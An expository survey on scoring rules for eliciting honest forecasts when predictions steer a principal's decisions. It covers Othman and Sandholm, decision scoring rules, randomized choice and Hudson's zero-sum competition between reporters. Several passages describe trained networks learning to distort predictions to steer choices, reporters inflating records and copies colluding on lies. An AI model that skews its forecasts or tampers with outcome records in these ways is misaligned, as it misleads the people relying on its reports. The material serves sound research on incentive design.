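1. The reporter can get G(p) for any option by stating lower probabilities for the others. Honesty is therefore best under the max rule only if G never falls as p rises. Otherwise, the reporter would sometimes gain by hiding the better option.
2. Symmetry implies that G(p) = G(1 − p), so G(0.25) = G(0.75). Since G cannot fall anywhere between these points, it must be flat between them. The same argument applies to every such pair, so G is flat everywhere.
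3. A strict incentive to be accurate about the option taken requires G to be strictly convex, as in the case where the estimate influences nothing. A flat function is not strictly convex.

A flat fee satisfies the first two steps but gives the reporter no reason to be accurate. Any symmetric rule that rewards accuracy also gives the reporter an incentive to hide the better option in some cases.

Ordinary scoring distorts some choices but not others. Under the Brier score, the expected score of an honest estimate is −p(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises as p approaches 0 or 1. If two options have success chances of 0.9 and 0.7, the better one is also more predictable, so the reporter does best by being honest. If the chances are 0.6 and 0.1, the reporter prefers the option that will probably fail, because its outcome is more predictable. Chen and Kash construct a quasi-strictly proper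 score for a "strange" decision rule that chooses the option whose probability is farthest from 0.5. The expected value of that score differs from that of the Brier score only by a constant. The Brier score would therefore suit a principal who wanted predictable outcomes, whether good or bad.

The theorem is about probabilities of success and failure, but a similar result holds for value estimates. Savage showed that squared error is the only strictly proper rule that depends just on the size of the error, and squared error fails in the running example.

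Some later descriptions overstate the theorem. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) summarizes it as showing that a principal cannot use one reporter's predictions to take the best option with certainty. But the theorem covers only symmetric scoring rules, which treat success and failure alike. Othman and Sandholm themselves found an asymmetric rule that is quasi-strictly proper for the max rule.

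The max rule still gives the reporter a reason to be accurate about the option taken, but other decision rules can remove that reason. Suppose the principal takes the safe option only if its stated value is at least 3. The reporter can then state 3, accept a squared error of 1, and avoid an expected squared error of 24. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, no ordinary proper scoring rule guarantees an accurate estimate even for the option taken if the rule has to work for every way the principal might respond to a forecast.

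### Overstated options are tried, and understated ones are dropped

Suppose a reporter states 2 for the safe option and 1 for the risky one, and the principal takes the safe option and receives 2. The report of 1 was honest if the risky option had a 10% chance of paying 10, but a lie if it had a 40% chance. The principal sees the same numbers in both cases, so no payment formula based on them can penalize the lie without penalizing the honest report equally. At most, a formula can make the reporter want the principal to take the better option.

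An overstatement is easier to catch. If the reporter states 6 for the risky option, the principal chooses that option and can compare the 6 with the reward it gets. One reward is weak evidence, but over many tries the average will settle near 4, and the principal can see that 6 was too high.

Whether the principal discovers an error depends on its size as well as its direction. A report of 3 for the risky option is too low, but the principal still takes the option and can discover the error. An overstatement also goes unnoticed if it is too small to get the option taken. The errors that harm the principal are the ones that change the choice. When an overstatement makes a worse option look best, the principal tries that option and is disappointed. But an understatement that makes the best option look worse than another can go unnoticed, because the principal takes the other option, which may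 perform exactly as forecast.

This can happen without dishonesty. A reporter who wrongly believes that the risky option has a 15% chance of paying will state 1.5, and the principal will keep taking the safe option, so neither of them will get evidence that the belief is wrong. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) describes the same asymmetry in people who learn from experience. Diners return to restaurants they liked and avoid those where they had a bad meal. If a good meal was a lucky exception, the next visit may correct the impression, but someone who never goes back cannot find out that a bad meal was the exception. Jerker Denrell and James March named the effect in 2001.

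Reporters can also gain from understating an option for reasons other than predictability. Chen and colleagues imagine a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher chance of profit in the final forecast. It pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. In the current forecast, solar has a 2/3 chance of profit and wind has a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports both beliefs honestly, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast has not changed. If the expert instead corrects the solar forecast but claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 for the correction. The company then has a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

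### What a good accuracy record can hide

Suppose two advisers each guide a client through 100 separate choices between the safe and the risky option. The first adviser is honest, so the client takes the risky option every time and earns about 400 in total. This adviser's average squared error is about 24. The second adviser always understates the risky option, so the client always takes the safe one and earns 200. This adviser's error is zero. Anyone who hires advisers by their accuracy records will pick the second.

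A check for systematic bias would not distinguish the two advisers either. The first adviser's estimates of 4 match an average reward of about 4, and the second's estimates of 2 match rewards of 2. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast observationally correct if it is accurate for every option the principal might take after hearing it, and counterfactually correct if it is accurate for the options the principal will not take. Both advisers' estimates are observationally correct, but only the first adviser's are also counterfactually correct.

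A good accuracy record is therefore evidence that an adviser understands the options their clients took, but much weaker evidence that those options were the right ones. In this example, the clients' total rewards would reveal the difference, but only because both clients faced the same choices. In practice, an adviser whose clients earn little may have had poor options to choose from. Getting evidence about rejected options requires an extra step, such as occasionally choosing at random or having reporters compete.

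Choosing advisers for their accuracy can also favor predictable options without anyone intending it. If some advisers are cautious and steer clients towards safe options, their errors will tend to be smaller, so firms that retain the most accurate advisers will tend to retain them. Hudson includes economic competition among the selection pressures that could produce AI systems whose predictions influence results in their own favor.

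Hudson also tested the incentive by training neural networks in a small simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated principal was more likely to take actions with a higher predicted value. The training rewarded accuracy on the action taken and adjusted the networks' predictions partly according to how they affected the principal's choice. The networks became more accurate about the actions the principal took, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. When it fell, the principal's average payoff stopped improving. The payoff kept rising with networks trained without the incentive to steer the choice.

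According to Hudson, the errors reinforce themselves. The worse a network's prediction for an action, the more the network loses if the principal takes that action, so training pushes it to make the action look less attractive. Training also discourages corrections that would make the principal more likely to take that action. Replacing the logarithmic score with the Brier score made no major difference. Hudson deliberately let the training account for each prediction's effect on the choice, so the experiment shows how the incentive affects a program that can respond to it, but not how often ordinary training would produce such a program.

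## Which scoring rules make both the recommendation and its estimated value honest?

A principal can keep the reporter from favoring predictable options by giving it a share of the reward. If the reporter receives 1% of the reward, it expects 0.04 from the risky option and 0.02 from the safe one, so it wants the principal to take the risky one. But this payment does not depend on the estimate, so the reporter has no reason to state the risky option's value as 4 rather than 40. Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out which payments encourage honesty about both the best option and its value.

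In their setting, the reporter recommends one option and states m, its expected reward. The principal takes that option, observes the reward y, and scores the report using a decision scoring rule, s(m, y). The rule is proper if the reporter maximizes its expected score by recommending the option it believes is best and stating the reward it expects from that option. The reporter could also estimate the value of every option and let the principal take the one with the highest estimate (the max rule), as long as the score depends only on the estimate and reward of the option taken.

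### The complete list of rules

Apart from some edge cases at the highest and lowest possible rewards, every proper decision scoring rule has the form

s(m, y) = f(m)(y − m) + ∫₀ᵐ f(t) dt + C,

where C is a constant and f is a function that is never negative and never decreases. This is the family of proper rules for a mean, with f as the slope of the convex function G, but with two new restrictions. The slope cannot be negative, and the principal can no longer add any term it likes that depends on y alone. Squared error contains such a term, −y², which is why it fails here.

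We can prove that these rules are proper by writing F(m) for the integral. F is convex because f never decreases, so by the earlier argument about straight lines that touch a convex curve, the reporter cannot do better than to state the recommended option's mean, μ. The first term of the score then averages zero, so the highest expected score for any option is F(μ) + C. The slope of F is f, which is never negative, so this expected score never falls as μ rises, and recommending the option with the highest mean gives the highest expected score.

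If f is strictly increasing, every false estimate and every inferior recommendation lowers the expected score. If f is a positive constant, the rule gives a fixed share of the reward, like the 1% stake, and creates a strict incentive for honesty only in the recommendation.

The argument that no other formula works starts with two options that have the same mean, such as a sure reward of 4 and the risky option. Suppose honest reports about them had different expected scores, with more for the sure reward. A tiny improvement to the risky option would make it the better one, but the reporter would still recommend the other. The honest score can therefore depend only on the mean. For a report of 4, this requires

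s(4, 4) = 0.6 s(4, 0) + 0.4 s(4, 10),

and a similar equation must hold for every other gamble with a mean of 4. All these equations hold only if the payment is a straight-line function of the reward. A payment of y² breaks this condition. It would lead the reporter to recommend the risky option, whose squared reward averages 40, over a sure reward of 5, whose square is 25.

The slope of the line is f(m), and it cannot be negative, because the reporter would then want the worst option. Now write the score as f(m)y − g(m), and take two possible means, a and b, with a above b. A reporter who believes the mean is a must not gain by stating b, and the reverse must also hold. Together, these conditions give

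b[f(a) − f(b)] ≤ g(a) − g(b) ≤ a[f(a) − f(b)].

Since b is less than a, f(a) cannot be less than f(b). When a and b are very close, the two bounds are almost equal, so they determine the change in g. Adding up these small changes gives the integral in the formula. Oesterheld and Conitzer can also derive the result from Frongillo and Kash's general theorem, which covers any score whose expected value is a straight-line function of the reporter's belief.

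### A rule that cancels the variance

If no option has a negative mean, the simplest strictly proper choice is f(m) = m. The score is then

m(y − m) + m²/2 = my − m²/2.

An honest report has an expected score of μ × μ − μ²/2 = μ²/2, which is 8 for the risky option and 2 for the safe one. For either option, reporting m instead of μ lowers the expected score by (m − μ)²/2. The table compares this rule with squared error.

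| Recommended | Stated value | Expected score, squared error | Expected score, my − m²/2 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| risky | 4 | −24 | 8 | 4 |
| risky | 6 | −28 | 6 | 4 |
| safe | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| safe | 4 | −4 | 0 | 2 |

Expanding the square shows how the two scores are related:

−½(y − m)² + ½y² = −½y² + my − ½m² + ½y² = my − m²/2.

The new score is minus half the squared error plus half the squared reward. When the report is honest, the error term averages minus half the variance. The reward term averages half the variance plus μ²/2, because the average squared reward is the variance plus the squared mean, μ². The variance cancels and leaves μ²/2, so the reporter no longer loses score by recommending an unpredictable option. The expected score is −12 + 20 = 8 for the risky option and 0 + 2 = 2 for the safe one.

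The rule treats high and low rewards differently, so Othman and Sandholm's theorem about symmetric rules does not apply. The rule also needs an adjustment if rewards can be negative. An option that loses 5 on average would have an honest score of 25/2 = 12.5, more than the risky option's 8, so the reporter would recommend the losing option. If no reward can be below −10, the principal can use f(m) = m + 10, which adds 10y to the score. The option that loses 5 then scores 12.5 − 50 = −37.5, and the risky option scores 8 + 40 = 48.

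### Shares at rising prices

Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret these rules as sales of shares in the principal's project. Each share pays 1 for every unit of reward. The rule my − m²/2 works like the market used earlier to illustrate squared error, except that the reporter can buy one share for every unit the price rises, instead of two claims.

A share in the risky option is worth 4 on average, so the reporter should stop buying when the price reaches 4. It then holds four shares, bought at an average price of 2, for a total of 8. The shares bring in 16 on average, so its expected profit is 8. If the reporter recommends the safe option, it buys two shares for a total of 2, receives 4 and makes a profit of 2. The reporter wants to recommend the best option because it will own shares in it, and the price at which it stops buying shows what it thinks a share is worth.

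In general, f(m) is the number of shares the reporter owns when the price reaches m. For example, the principal could give away one share and offer one more at a price of 3. A reporter who believes the best option has a mean of 4 would buy the second share, but so would one who believes the mean is 9. If the price rose smoothly instead, they would stop buying at different prices.

The prices must be the same for every option. If the principal sold shares in the safe option at a fifth of the usual price, the reporter would buy ten of them for 10 and receive 20. Its profit of 10 would be more than the 8 it could expect from the risky option.

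### What the principal cannot learn

A principal may want to know more than the recommended option's expected utility. A hospital choosing a treatment, for example, might also ask for the chance of a severe complication. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from degenerate cases, a proper decision scoring rule cannot give the reporter a strict incentive to be honest about anything else in the option's outcome distribution, such as its variance or the probability of a particular event. If only two rewards are possible, the principal can calculate their probabilities from the expected utility, but with three or more it generally cannot.

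The proof uses the fact that honest reports about options with the same mean must have the same expected score, which is V for a mean of 4. Suppose a reporter claims that an option certain to pay 4 instead pays 0 with probability 0.3, 4 with probability 0.5 and 10 with probability 0.2. This false description is an equal mixture of a sure 4 and the risky option, which pays 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. If the description were true, its expected score would be V, which is the average of its expected scores when the reward is certain to be 4 and when the reward comes from the risky option. Neither score can exceed V, because an honest report would earn V in both cases and no false report can do better. Both must therefore equal V, so the reporter loses nothing by giving the false description.

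Under the theorem, the principal has only one way to check a description. If a reporter says a reward of 0 is impossible and the reward turns out to be 0, the principal can fine the reporter. Honest reporters never pay this fine, so it does not distort their recommendations, but it catches only descriptions that rule out something possible.

The principal can also pay for predictions about facts that its choice cannot influence. Suppose it will see the result of a customer survey before it decides. The reporter can recommend an option for each possible result and predict which result will occur. The principal can safely add an ordinary Brier score for the survey prediction, since the recommendation doesn't affect the survey.

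Chen and colleagues studied principals whose preferences may not be expected utilities. They proved that a rule can elicit the preferred option exactly when a convex function of the outcome probabilities can represent the preferences. No such rule exists for a principal who would rather toss a coin between two options than take either one. If the function is strictly convex, a rule can also elicit the full distribution for the recommended option. A principal who values predictability for its own sake might have such preferences. An expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so it is convex but not strictly convex.

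### Several reporters and the ban on short selling

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the analysis to reporters who start with the same beliefs but have different private information. In one arrangement, each reporter states its own information and gives a recommendation and a value estimate for each possible set of reports from the others. The principal takes the option that most of them recommend and pays each reporter using a decision scoring rule. If the others are honest, each reporter does best by being honest too.

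They also prove a converse. Suppose that, whatever the others have said, a reporter might still have information that changes which option looks best and what it is worth. Any payment scheme that leads to the best choice must then give this reporter a proper decision scoring rule. Since f cannot be negative, nobody may hold a negative number of shares, as short sellers do when they bet that a price will fall. Short selling would let a reporter profit from the project's failure, and so give them a reason to recommend a bad option.

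This rules out paying each reporter for the improvement on the previous estimate, as the company did in the solar and wind example. Suppose an estimate m scores my − m²/2 when the reward is y, and the first reporter recommends the risky option and states 6. The second reporter knows that the risky option's mean reward is 4, and will receive its own score minus the score of the earlier estimate on the same reward. If it honestly states 4, it expects 8 − 6 = 2. If it instead persuades the principal to take the safe option, which pays 2, and states 2, its own score is 2 and the earlier estimate scores 6 × 2 − 18 = −6, so it receives 8. By lowering the estimate, the second reporter has in effect sold shares, so it gains from a low reward.

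Without such subtraction, the principal has to pay for information that makes no difference. For example, a reporter's research might either confirm that the principal's favorite option has a mean of 4, as everyone thought, or reveal that the favorite is worthless and a neglected option has a mean of 4. The second result raises the principal's expected reward by 4 and the first doesn't raise it, but the reporter's expected score must be the same in both cases. The only way Oesterheld and Conitzer see to pay more for useful research is to set the number of shares in advance, according to how much the principal would pay for access to the reporter's information.

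The requirement does not apply to a reporter who cannot influence the choice. If one reporter knows the best option for certain, the principal can follow that reporter's recommendation and ask someone else to predict the outcome. An ordinary Brier score can then elicit the second reporter's whole distribution over outcomes.

### Does the reward measure what the principal wants?

The reporter maximizes whatever number the contract uses as the reward, so its recommendation will ignore anything the principal cares about that the number omits. For example, a third option might have a recorded reward of 5 but be worth only 1 to the principal after unrecorded harms are subtracted. Under the rule my − m²/2, the reporter would recommend this option, estimate its value at 5, and score 12.5. The estimate would match the recorded reward exactly.

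Paying the reporter a share of the money can also produce the wrong recommendation. If the principal's utility is the square root of the money it receives, the safe option has an expected utility of 1.41 and the risky one only 1.26, but a reporter paid in proportion to the money would still recommend the risky one. To get the right recommendation, the principal must pay in proportion to its own utility.

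Hudson objects that decision scoring rules require the principal to specify a utility function, which is often difficult when an option can affect many things. The outcome may also change what the principal values or prevent it from reporting its utility honestly. Hudson's alternative has reporters compete on accuracy and does not require converting the outcome into a utility score.

The objection is strongest if the principal has to write down a complete formula in advance. A decision scoring rule requires less, because the principal can wait for the result and grade only that outcome. Grading afterwards makes the measurement easier but doesn't make it reliable, because the reporter will recommend the option it expects to be graded highest. The reporter therefore has an incentive to recommend an option that would leave the principal misinformed or easier to please.

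Tampering with the record causes a similar problem. A reporter with four shares gains 4 for each unit it can add to the recorded reward. If it can add 2 to the risky option's reward, it should state 6 from the start, which raises its expected score from 8 to 18. The average recorded reward will then be 6, so the false record will make the estimate look accurate. The reporter also has a reason to recommend options whose records are easier to inflate.

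### Risk, liability and outside interests

The proof that honesty is best assumes that the reporter cares only about the average profit. Under the rule my − m²/2, a reporter who honestly values the risky option gains 32 if it pays and loses 8 if it does not. A reporter with savings of 8 and square-root utility would still recommend the risky option, but would state about 2.3 instead of 4 to buy fewer shares. One who cares only about the worst case would recommend the safe option, which guarantees a profit of 2. *Principal and expert agent*, a working paper on contracts with advisers who make risky decisions, also shows that, in one sense, distorting the decision reduces the risk a risk-averse adviser bears.

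Waiving the reporter's losses would make things worse, because its best report on the risky option would then be 10. A higher estimate would increase its payment after a success and cost it nothing after a failure. When all rewards lie between 0 and 10, the largest possible loss is 50, so paying the reporter a fixed fee of 50 would cover every loss without changing the incentives. The principal can reduce the required fee by scaling down the whole rule.

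Rewarding the reporter with a chance to win a prize addresses both problems. The principal can add 50 to the score, divide by 100, and use the result as the probability of winning. An honest reporter then has a 58% chance of winning after recommending the risky option and a 52% chance after recommending the safe one. Like other rules of this kind, this method depends on the reporter treating compound chances consistently.

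The reporter may also care which option the principal takes. If a consultant will receive an outside fee of 7 when the principal takes the safe option, recommending it brings 2 + 7 = 9, compared with 8 for the risky one. Doubling the score would change these totals to 11 and 16, so the honest recommendation would pay more. But the payments needed to outweigh the fee grow as the options get closer in value. If the safe option gave 3.9, the honest scores would differ by about 0.4, and the principal would have to multiply them by about 18.

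Boutilier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), studied reporters who have their own utility for each decision. In Boutilier's solution, as Chen and colleagues describe it, the principal compensates the reporter for what it loses when the principal takes an option the reporter likes less. Boutilier assumes that the decision does not affect the event being forecast, so the solution does not directly cover a choice between the safe and the risky option.

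Some reporters can also influence the outcome. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) gives the example of a company's internal market on whether a product will launch successfully, which may reward employees for sabotaging the launch. The paper characterizes the proper scoring rules that never reward harmful actions. With n participants, such a scheme can cost the principal on the order of n times as much as one without this protection.

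### What the contracts cost

If the reporter already has the information and has no outside interests, the principal can get an honest report for almost no money. Multiplying the score by a positive number leaves the best report unchanged, so paying the reporter a trillionth of the profit would be enough in theory. The size of the payment matters when the reporter has to spend money or effort to learn something.

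Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (2020) studies a principal who does not know what reporters could find out or how much the research would cost. A contract's regret is the difference between what the principal keeps and what it could have kept if it had controlled the research and paid only its cost. The paper looks for the contract with the smallest worst-case regret.

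Suppose a single reporter's research would raise the expected profit by 100,000 euros, and the principal offers the reporter a fixed share of the gain. With a share of 30%, the principal gives away 30,000 euros unnecessarily if the research is free. If the research costs slightly more than 30,000 euros, the reporter won't do it, and the principal misses out on a net gain of almost 70,000 euros. Raising the share increases the first loss and reduces the second. The larger of the two losses is smallest at a share of one half, where each is about 50,000 euros.

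With n reporters, the best contract gives each of them 1/(n + 1) of the gain, and the worst-case regret is n/(n + 1) of the gain. Nine reporters would together receive 90%. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other payment scheme has a lower worst-case regret, even if it also uses the reporters' predictions. The shares are this large because the principal knows so little. If it knew that the reporters' research costs were low, it could offer much less.

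It can also do better if all the reporters have access to the same sources at the same cost, and the research either is useless until complete or contains a redundant part. With three reporters, the best shares are then about 35%, 18% and 12%, and the worst-case regret falls from 75% to about 65% of the gain. The shares differ even though the reporters are identical, because equal shares large enough to pay for expensive research by everyone would give away too much when research is cheap.

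All of these contracts pay fixed shares, so they do not reward an accurate estimate of the option's value. Adding such a reward can distort what the reporter chooses to investigate. Under the rule my − m²/2, suppose the reporter can find out whether market conditions make the risky option's mean 5.5 or 2.5, with equal probability. The principal will take the risky option in both cases, so the research does not help the principal. But the reporter's expected score rises from 8 to (5.5² + 2.5²)/4 = 9.125, because the reporter can buy more shares when they are worth more.

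Another investigation has a 10% chance of revealing an option with a mean of 5, and otherwise leaves the risky option as the best choice. It raises the principal's expected reward by 0.1, but the reporter's expected score rises only to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 12.5 = 8.45. If both investigations cost the same and the reporter can do only one, it will choose the useless one. Oesterheld and Conitzer report that fixed shares are the only rules that elicit the best option without ever making irrelevant research more attractive than relevant research. A principal who wants the reporter to find the best option may therefore have to stop rewarding accurate estimates of its value.

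## Can the values of options that are not chosen be elicited too?

A decision scoring rule gives the reporter a reason to recommend the best option and state its value, but no reason to work out what the other options are worth. The principal may want those values too. A factory owner who buys one machine may need another next year and would like to know how much less the second-best one was worth. Someone training a program to propose options needs a value for every proposal, but may be able to carry out only one.

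If the principal always takes the option with the highest estimate, no payment formula can elicit the other values from a single reporter, because the principal never sees the rewards of the options it rejects.

Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When several reporters speak in turn, a scheme can give them a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if each option has some chance of being chosen by the principal. There are exceptions with a single reporter, but they are too rare to be useful.

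### Taking every option some of the time

The principal can therefore choose at random, giving every option a nonzero probability, and divide the reporter's score by the probability of the chosen option. These probabilities may depend on the report. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that they can come close to the max rule by strongly favoring the options with the best forecasts.

Suppose the principal takes the risky option with probability φ and the safe one with probability 1 − φ. The reporter's expected payment is

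φ × (expected score on risky)/φ + (1 − φ) × (expected score on safe)/(1 − φ).

Both probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the two expected scores. The reporter can still influence which option the principal takes, but this no longer affects its expected payment. It maximizes the sum by maximizing each expected score, which under a strictly proper rule means stating both values honestly.

In the running example, suppose the principal takes the option with the higher estimate with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01. Under squared error, an honest reporter's expected score is −24, with 0 from the safe option and −24 from the risky one. If the reporter instead states 1 for the risky option, the principal takes the safe one 99% of the time. In the other 1% of cases, the principal multiplies the squared error, which averages 24 + 3² = 33, by 100, so the expected score is −33.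 Under the max rule, the same lie raised the expected score from −24 to 0.

The method also corrects the payments in the solar and wind example, where an expert could earn 2/9 by falsely claiming that wind had no chance of profit. If the company randomizes its choice and divides the payments by the probabilities, the expert expects to earn 2/9 by correcting the solar forecast, even if the company usually invests in wind. The false claim about wind would cost the expert 8/25, for a net loss of about 0.10. This assumes that the expert speaks only once, since an expert who can speak again may profit by misleading the others first.

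Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know that some questions are more likely to be graded, they will neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and giving more weight to the ones graded less often.

### What rare tests cost

An honest reporter can lose a lot when the principal rarely takes the risky option. Suppose the safe option gives 5 instead of 2, so it ranks first in an honest report. The principal then takes the risky option 1% of the time. If it pays 10, the squared error is 36 and the reporter loses 36/0.01 = 3,600. The expected score is still −24, but it now comes from rare, very large penalties.

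The principal can choose how often to test the risky option. The table shows what the principal loses by doing this and how it affects an honest reporter.

| Chance of taking the risky option | Average reward given up | Largest penalty | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 72 | 28 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 360 | 78 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 3,600 | 258 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 36,000 | 819 |

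With a 1% chance, luck would still typically move an honest reporter's average score by about 9 after 800 decisions, which is as much as the reporter would lose on average by stating 1 instead of 4.

Few reporters could pay a penalty of 3,600, but capping the penalty would change the best report. With a cap of 100, the reporter would do best to state 0 for the risky option, because it would then pay nothing in the 60% of tests where the reward is 0. If it honestly reported 4, it would pay the full 100 in every test.

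The principal can take on the risk instead. In Chen and colleagues' complete list of strictly proper schemes, only the part of the payment that depends on the result needs to be divided by the probability of choosing the option taken. For value estimates, the principal can multiply twice the stated value of that option by its reward, divide by the probability of choosing it, subtract the squares of both estimates, and pay the reporter the result. An honest reporter who states 5 and 4 never loses more than 25 + 16 = 41. But if the principal tests the risky option and its reward is 10, the principal owes the reporter 7,959.

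The scheme also depends on the principal's willingness to take an option it believes is bad. Chen and colleagues call this commitment "possibly noncredible", and Hudson doubts that people could keep it when an option is bad enough. Suppose the safe option gives 2 again, and the reporter expects the principal to back out of half of the unwelcome draws but still divide by 0.01. Stating slightly less than 2 for the risky option would then score about −14 in expectation, compared with −24 for honesty. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities of their choices, and that a learning program needs more training data as the probabilities get smaller.

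### Programs that learn from randomized choices

Randomized choice is most practical for a program that makes many similar, low-stakes decisions. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after slot machines with unknown payouts. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated a bandit problem in which several learning programs each held part of the information.

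In each round, the principal chose between two urns and wanted one of the "red" type, in which two thirds of the balls were red. In the other type, one third were red. Each program drew one ball, received the previous program's probabilities that each urn was the red type, and revised them. The principal took the urn with the higher final probability 90% of the time. It paid each program the improvement it made in the logarithmic score, divided by the probability with which the principal chose the urn it took.

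With 3, 5, 9 or 15 programs, the final probabilities came close to those of an ideal reasoner who had seen every ball. A single program that saw all the balls became about equally accurate, but it took longer to train as the number of balls increased. The principal earned less than the ideal reasoner would have, because it chose the less promising urn 10% of the time.

Wang and Pfeiffer also tried the max rule. A lone program could then raise its score by understating its estimate for the urn it had no ball from, because it earned more when the principal chose the other urn. Some programs learned to do this, but most learned to report honestly even though this scored lower. With three programs, the first overstated its estimates for both urns and collected most of the payments, but the later ones corrected those estimates so well that the principal chose about as well as before.

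These programs learned by small adjustments, and an understatement too small to change the principal's choice only lowers the score. An incentive to understate may therefore have little effect on programs that learn this way. It matters more for a reporter that can work out the consequences of a large lie, or for networks like those in Hudson's experiment, whose training accounted for their influence on the choice.

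### Scoring reporters against each other

Hudson's own solution doesn't require the principal to take bad options. At least two reporters value every option, and each receives its own proper score on the option taken minus the average score of the others. The scores add up to zero. With two reporters and squared error, the first one receives

(m₂ − y)² − (m₁ − y)²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two estimates for the option taken. If that option's mean is μ, the expected score is (m₂ − μ)² − (m₁ − μ)². The variance of the reward raises both reporters' squared errors equally and cancels, so neither gains from steering the principal toward a predictable option.

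The principal also needs a way to choose when the reporters disagree. Hudson proposes the optimistic-max rule, under which the principal believes the highest estimate reported for each option and chooses the option with the highest such estimate. The table shows the results in the running example, where the true values are 2 and 4.

| First reporter (safe, risky) | Second reporter (safe, risky) | Option taken | First reporter's expected score |
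|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 2, 4 | risky | 0 |
| 2, 1 | 2, 4 | risky | −9 |
| 2, 1 | 2, 1 | safe | 0 |
| 2, 4 | 2, 1 | risky | 9 |
| 5, 4 | 5, 4 | safe | 0 |
| 2, 4 | 5, 4 | safe | 9 |

If both reporters understate the risky option, either can gain 9 by switching to the truth, because one high estimate is enough to get the option tested. If both overstate the safe option, either can correct its own estimate without changing the principal's choice, because the principal still believes the other's higher estimate. If the principal believed the lowest estimates instead, one reporter could permanently block the risky option by understating it.

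### Why the best option wins

Hudson proves that the principal takes the best option in every equilibrium, meaning every set of reports where no reporter can do better by changing only its own report. The proof assumes that all reporters know the true odds. For two reporters, and ignoring ties, it goes as follows.

1. Both expected scores must be zero. Each reporter can get zero by copying the other, and the scores add up to zero, so neither can have more.
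2. No estimate can exceed 4, the true mean of the best option. If one did, the principal would take an option that somebody had overstated. The other reporter could state that option's true mean without changing the choice, and would have a positive expected score, contradicting step 1.
3. Neither reporter can state less than 4 for the risky option. If one did, the other could state exactly 4. No competing estimate would be higher, so the principal would take the risky option, and the honest reporter would again have a positive expected score.

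Both reporters must therefore state 4 for the risky option, and the principal takes it. Hudson's theorem covers reports of full probability distributions, so the principal can also learn the chance of a severe complication or any other outcome of the option it takes. A decision scoring rule cannot elicit these probabilities from a single reporter.

The rule limits the error in the estimates of rejected options, but does not fully elicit their values. Suppose the safe option is worth 2 and the second reporter states −1, an error of 3. The first reporter could state slightly more than 4, an error of just over 2, and win the comparison when the principal takes the safe option. This works whenever the second reporter's error is greater than 2, so in equilibrium the estimates of the safe option must lie between 0 and 4.

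To get exact values for every option, the principal can promise to take an option on which the reporters disagree or, if they agree on every option, the one with the highest stated value. If both state the same false value for the safe option, either can win by correcting it, because the principal will then take that option and test its value. Honesty about everything is the only equilibrium, and the principal takes the best option. But if the reporters make even tiny errors, they will disagree about every option, and the principal's choice won't depend on the options' values.

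The principal can also randomize only among options that it would be willing to take if it knew the truth. Under some conditions on how it randomizes, the reporters then have a strict incentive to be honest about all of those options. The principal never has to risk a disastrous option. It also does not have to divide by small probabilities, because equally honest reporters have an expected score of zero on every option.

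Some principals may find it hard to ignore the lower estimates. Averaging the estimates also works with two reporters if the principal maximizes expected utility, but it can fail with more. Suppose ten reporters all state 2 for the safe option and 0 for the risky one. If one reporter changed the 0 to 4, the risky option's average would rise only to 0.4. The principal would still take the safe option, so no reporter would have a reason to correct the error on their own.

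Hudson also shows that the principal can search a long list of options by halving it repeatedly instead of comparing the options one by one. At each step, it asks what will happen if it continues the search in each half, and keeps the better half. This takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options. If a separate forecaster first predicts which option the principal will choose, a single comparison between that option and all the rest is enough.

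### Is zero-sum scoring the only way?

Hudson's uniqueness theorem concerns symmetric scoring rules, which do not favor any outcome over another. If such a rule can be quasi-strictly proper whatever the principal's preferences are, it must subtract the average of the other reporters' scores in this way. The rule can vary only by an added term that depends on the other reports alone, which the reporter cannot influence.

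As in Othman and Sandholm's theorem, symmetry means that an honest reporter's expected score must be the same for every option. A single reporter's strictly proper score cannot do this because its expected value is higher for predictable options. Subtracting the other reporters' scores on the same result cancels this difference.

Hudson concludes that training is unlikely to produce the right incentives by accident. This conclusion holds only for symmetric rules. The decision scoring rules in the previous section give higher scores when the reward is higher, so the theorem does not apply to them.

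### When reporters know different things

The proof fails if the reporters have different information. Suppose the first reporter knows that the safe option is worth 2 and the risky one 4, while the second wrongly believes, and honestly reports, that the safe option is worth 3.5 and the risky one 3. If the first reporter is honest, the principal takes the risky option and the first reporter's expected score is (3 − 4)² = 1. If the first reporter instead states 3 for the risky option, the principal takes the safe one because the second reporter valued it at 3.5. The first reporter then scores (3.5 − 2)² = 2.25, and the principal receives 2 instead of 4.

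The first reporter no longer cares which option is predictable, but it wants the principal to take the option its rival is most wrong about. Randomized choice avoids this problem because dividing the score by the probability of the chosen option removes the benefit of steering the choice, whatever the other reporters believe.

Hudson lists weakening this assumption as future work, and now doubts that any pair of rules can guarantee honesty when reporters have private information. One difficulty is that a reporter is scored on an option only if the principal takes it, and that choice reveals something about what the other reporters said. The estimate with the best expected score may therefore differ from what the reporter believed beforehand.

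Using two copies of the same program would give both reporters the same information, but the method would work only if each copy treated the other's report as fixed. A program that expects its copy to report whatever it reports will expect a score of zero from every report, true or false. Two reporters who can make agreements also lose nothing by agreeing on a lie, so even a small bribe from a supplier could be enough to make them lie.

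### Hudson's experiment

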